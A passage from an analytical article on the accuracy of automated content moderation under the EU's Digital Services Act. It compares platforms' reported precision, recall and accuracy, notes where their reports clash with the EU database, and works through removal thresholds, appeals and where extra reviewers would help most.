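| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
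| YouTube ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The platforms appear to have tested their systems on very different mixtures of content. About 1% of YouTube's items violated the rules, so a program that never flagged anything would match its accuracy of 98.9%. TikTok's accuracy is lower than the 96% it could get by flagging everything. Facebook missed nearly half of the violations in its sample but still reported an accuracy that rounds to 100%.

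Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of items. At 94% precision and 95% recall, the system makes about 12 errors for every 100 violations it correctly flags, so its accuracy would be at least 89.6%, higher than Snapchat reports, even if the set contained no harmless items that the system left alone. Snapchat may have averaged its figures over countries or calculated them from different samples. Other platforms may have done the same, which would make their implied shares unreliable too.

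The platforms also broke down their figures differently. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official languages and X for seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Even if every platform filled in the templates the same way, their different rules and shares of violating posts would make precision hard to compare.

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the EU's database of individual moderation decisions and found that the totals often did not match. For actions YouTube took against user content on its own initiative, the report lists 29.95 million and the database 0.17 million. Facebook's totals are much closer, at 171.8 million and 183.9 million. Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation, but none of its entries in the database is marked as fully automated. Because the company's own records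 are inconsistent about which decisions are automated, an error rate for those decisions means little.

Counts of successful appeals across the EU have the same weakness. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. Many people got their posts or accounts back, but this count isn't an error rate without the matching number of decisions.

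### When a better classifier is worth the cost

A platform can reduce wrongful removals without a new model by raising its removal threshold. In this invented example, a classifier estimates the chance that each post violates a rule, and the platform removes every post scored above 50%.

| Estimated chance of violating | Posts | Violating | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 80,000 | 78,000 | 2,000 |
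| 80–95% | 20,000 | 17,500 | 2,500 |
| 50–80% | 20,000 | 13,000 | 7,000 |

The platform removes 11,500 harmless posts, and its precision is 90.4%. Raising the threshold to 80% keeps up 7,000 of those harmless posts and increases precision to 95.5%, but it also leaves up 13,000 more violating posts. The change is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is at least 1.9 times as bad as a missed violation (13,000 / 7,000).

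If a wrongful removal is *W* times as bad as a missed violation, the platform should remove a post when its chance of violating is above *W*/(1 + *W*). If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. For mild insults, a platform might consider a wrongful removal nine times as bad and remove only posts above 90%. For credible threats of violence, it might consider a missed violation nine times as bad and remove every post above 10%, or at least send it to a reviewer. Most posts removed near that threshold will be harmless, so low precision on threats can be a deliberate choice.

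Now suppose a new model, at the old threshold, removes 13% fewer harmless posts (about 1,500) and 10% more violating ones (10,850). The higher threshold is better than the new model only if a wrongful removal is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a missed violation. But raising the threshold takes almost no work, and a platform can do that and adopt the new model.

The new model helps less when it replaces only human decisions. People made about 4.5 million of Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the EU data. If 10% of those were wrong, a model that made 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly remove about 58,000 fewer posts in six months. Over the same period, Facebook restored 786,000 posts after complaints.

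Appeals also use reviewers' time efficiently. Facebook restored one post for about every three complaints, whereas reviewers checking removals at random would need to read about ten to find a mistake if 10% were wrong. But appeals don't help people who don't make them, and a restored post may have lost its audience even though Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints.

An appeal also needs a reviewer who can see what the first decision missed. According to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), the only way to contest a wrongful account ban at Meta is often through more AI, although Meta maintains that people make the final decision on such appeals. If the same kind of model makes both decisions, a misreading of the policy may go uncorrected on appeal, and the low overturn rate will look like an improvement. EU users can take some disputes to an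 outside body instead, such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about posts that platforms removed and harmful posts they left up.

Extra reviewers are most useful where errors are concentrated. Going by overturn rates, that means Italian and Spanish rather than Romanian, where the rate is 6.0%. A random sample in each language would be a better guide because it doesn't depend on who complains. Hiring people to recheck English spam would probably achieve much less for the same money.

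Sometimes the rule needs to change. When users appealed, Facebook restored 55% of posts removed for nudity but only 12% of those removed for hateful conduct. Successful nudity appeals may result from a poor classifier, a threshold that is too low, or a rule with exceptions, such as medical images, that are hard for a machine to apply. If reviewers also disagree about the exceptions, a clearer rule would help more than a better model. A narrower rule would also reduce mistakes, but partly by allowing posts that some users consider harmful.

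Meta's case for the new models is therefore strongest where they find many more violations without removing more harmless posts, as in its tests on sexual solicitation. Where accuracy improves by a percentage point or less, Meta probably benefits more from the savings on staff. Spending part of those savings on appeals and on reviewers for the languages with the most errors could prevent or correct more wrongful removals than the improvement in accuracy does.
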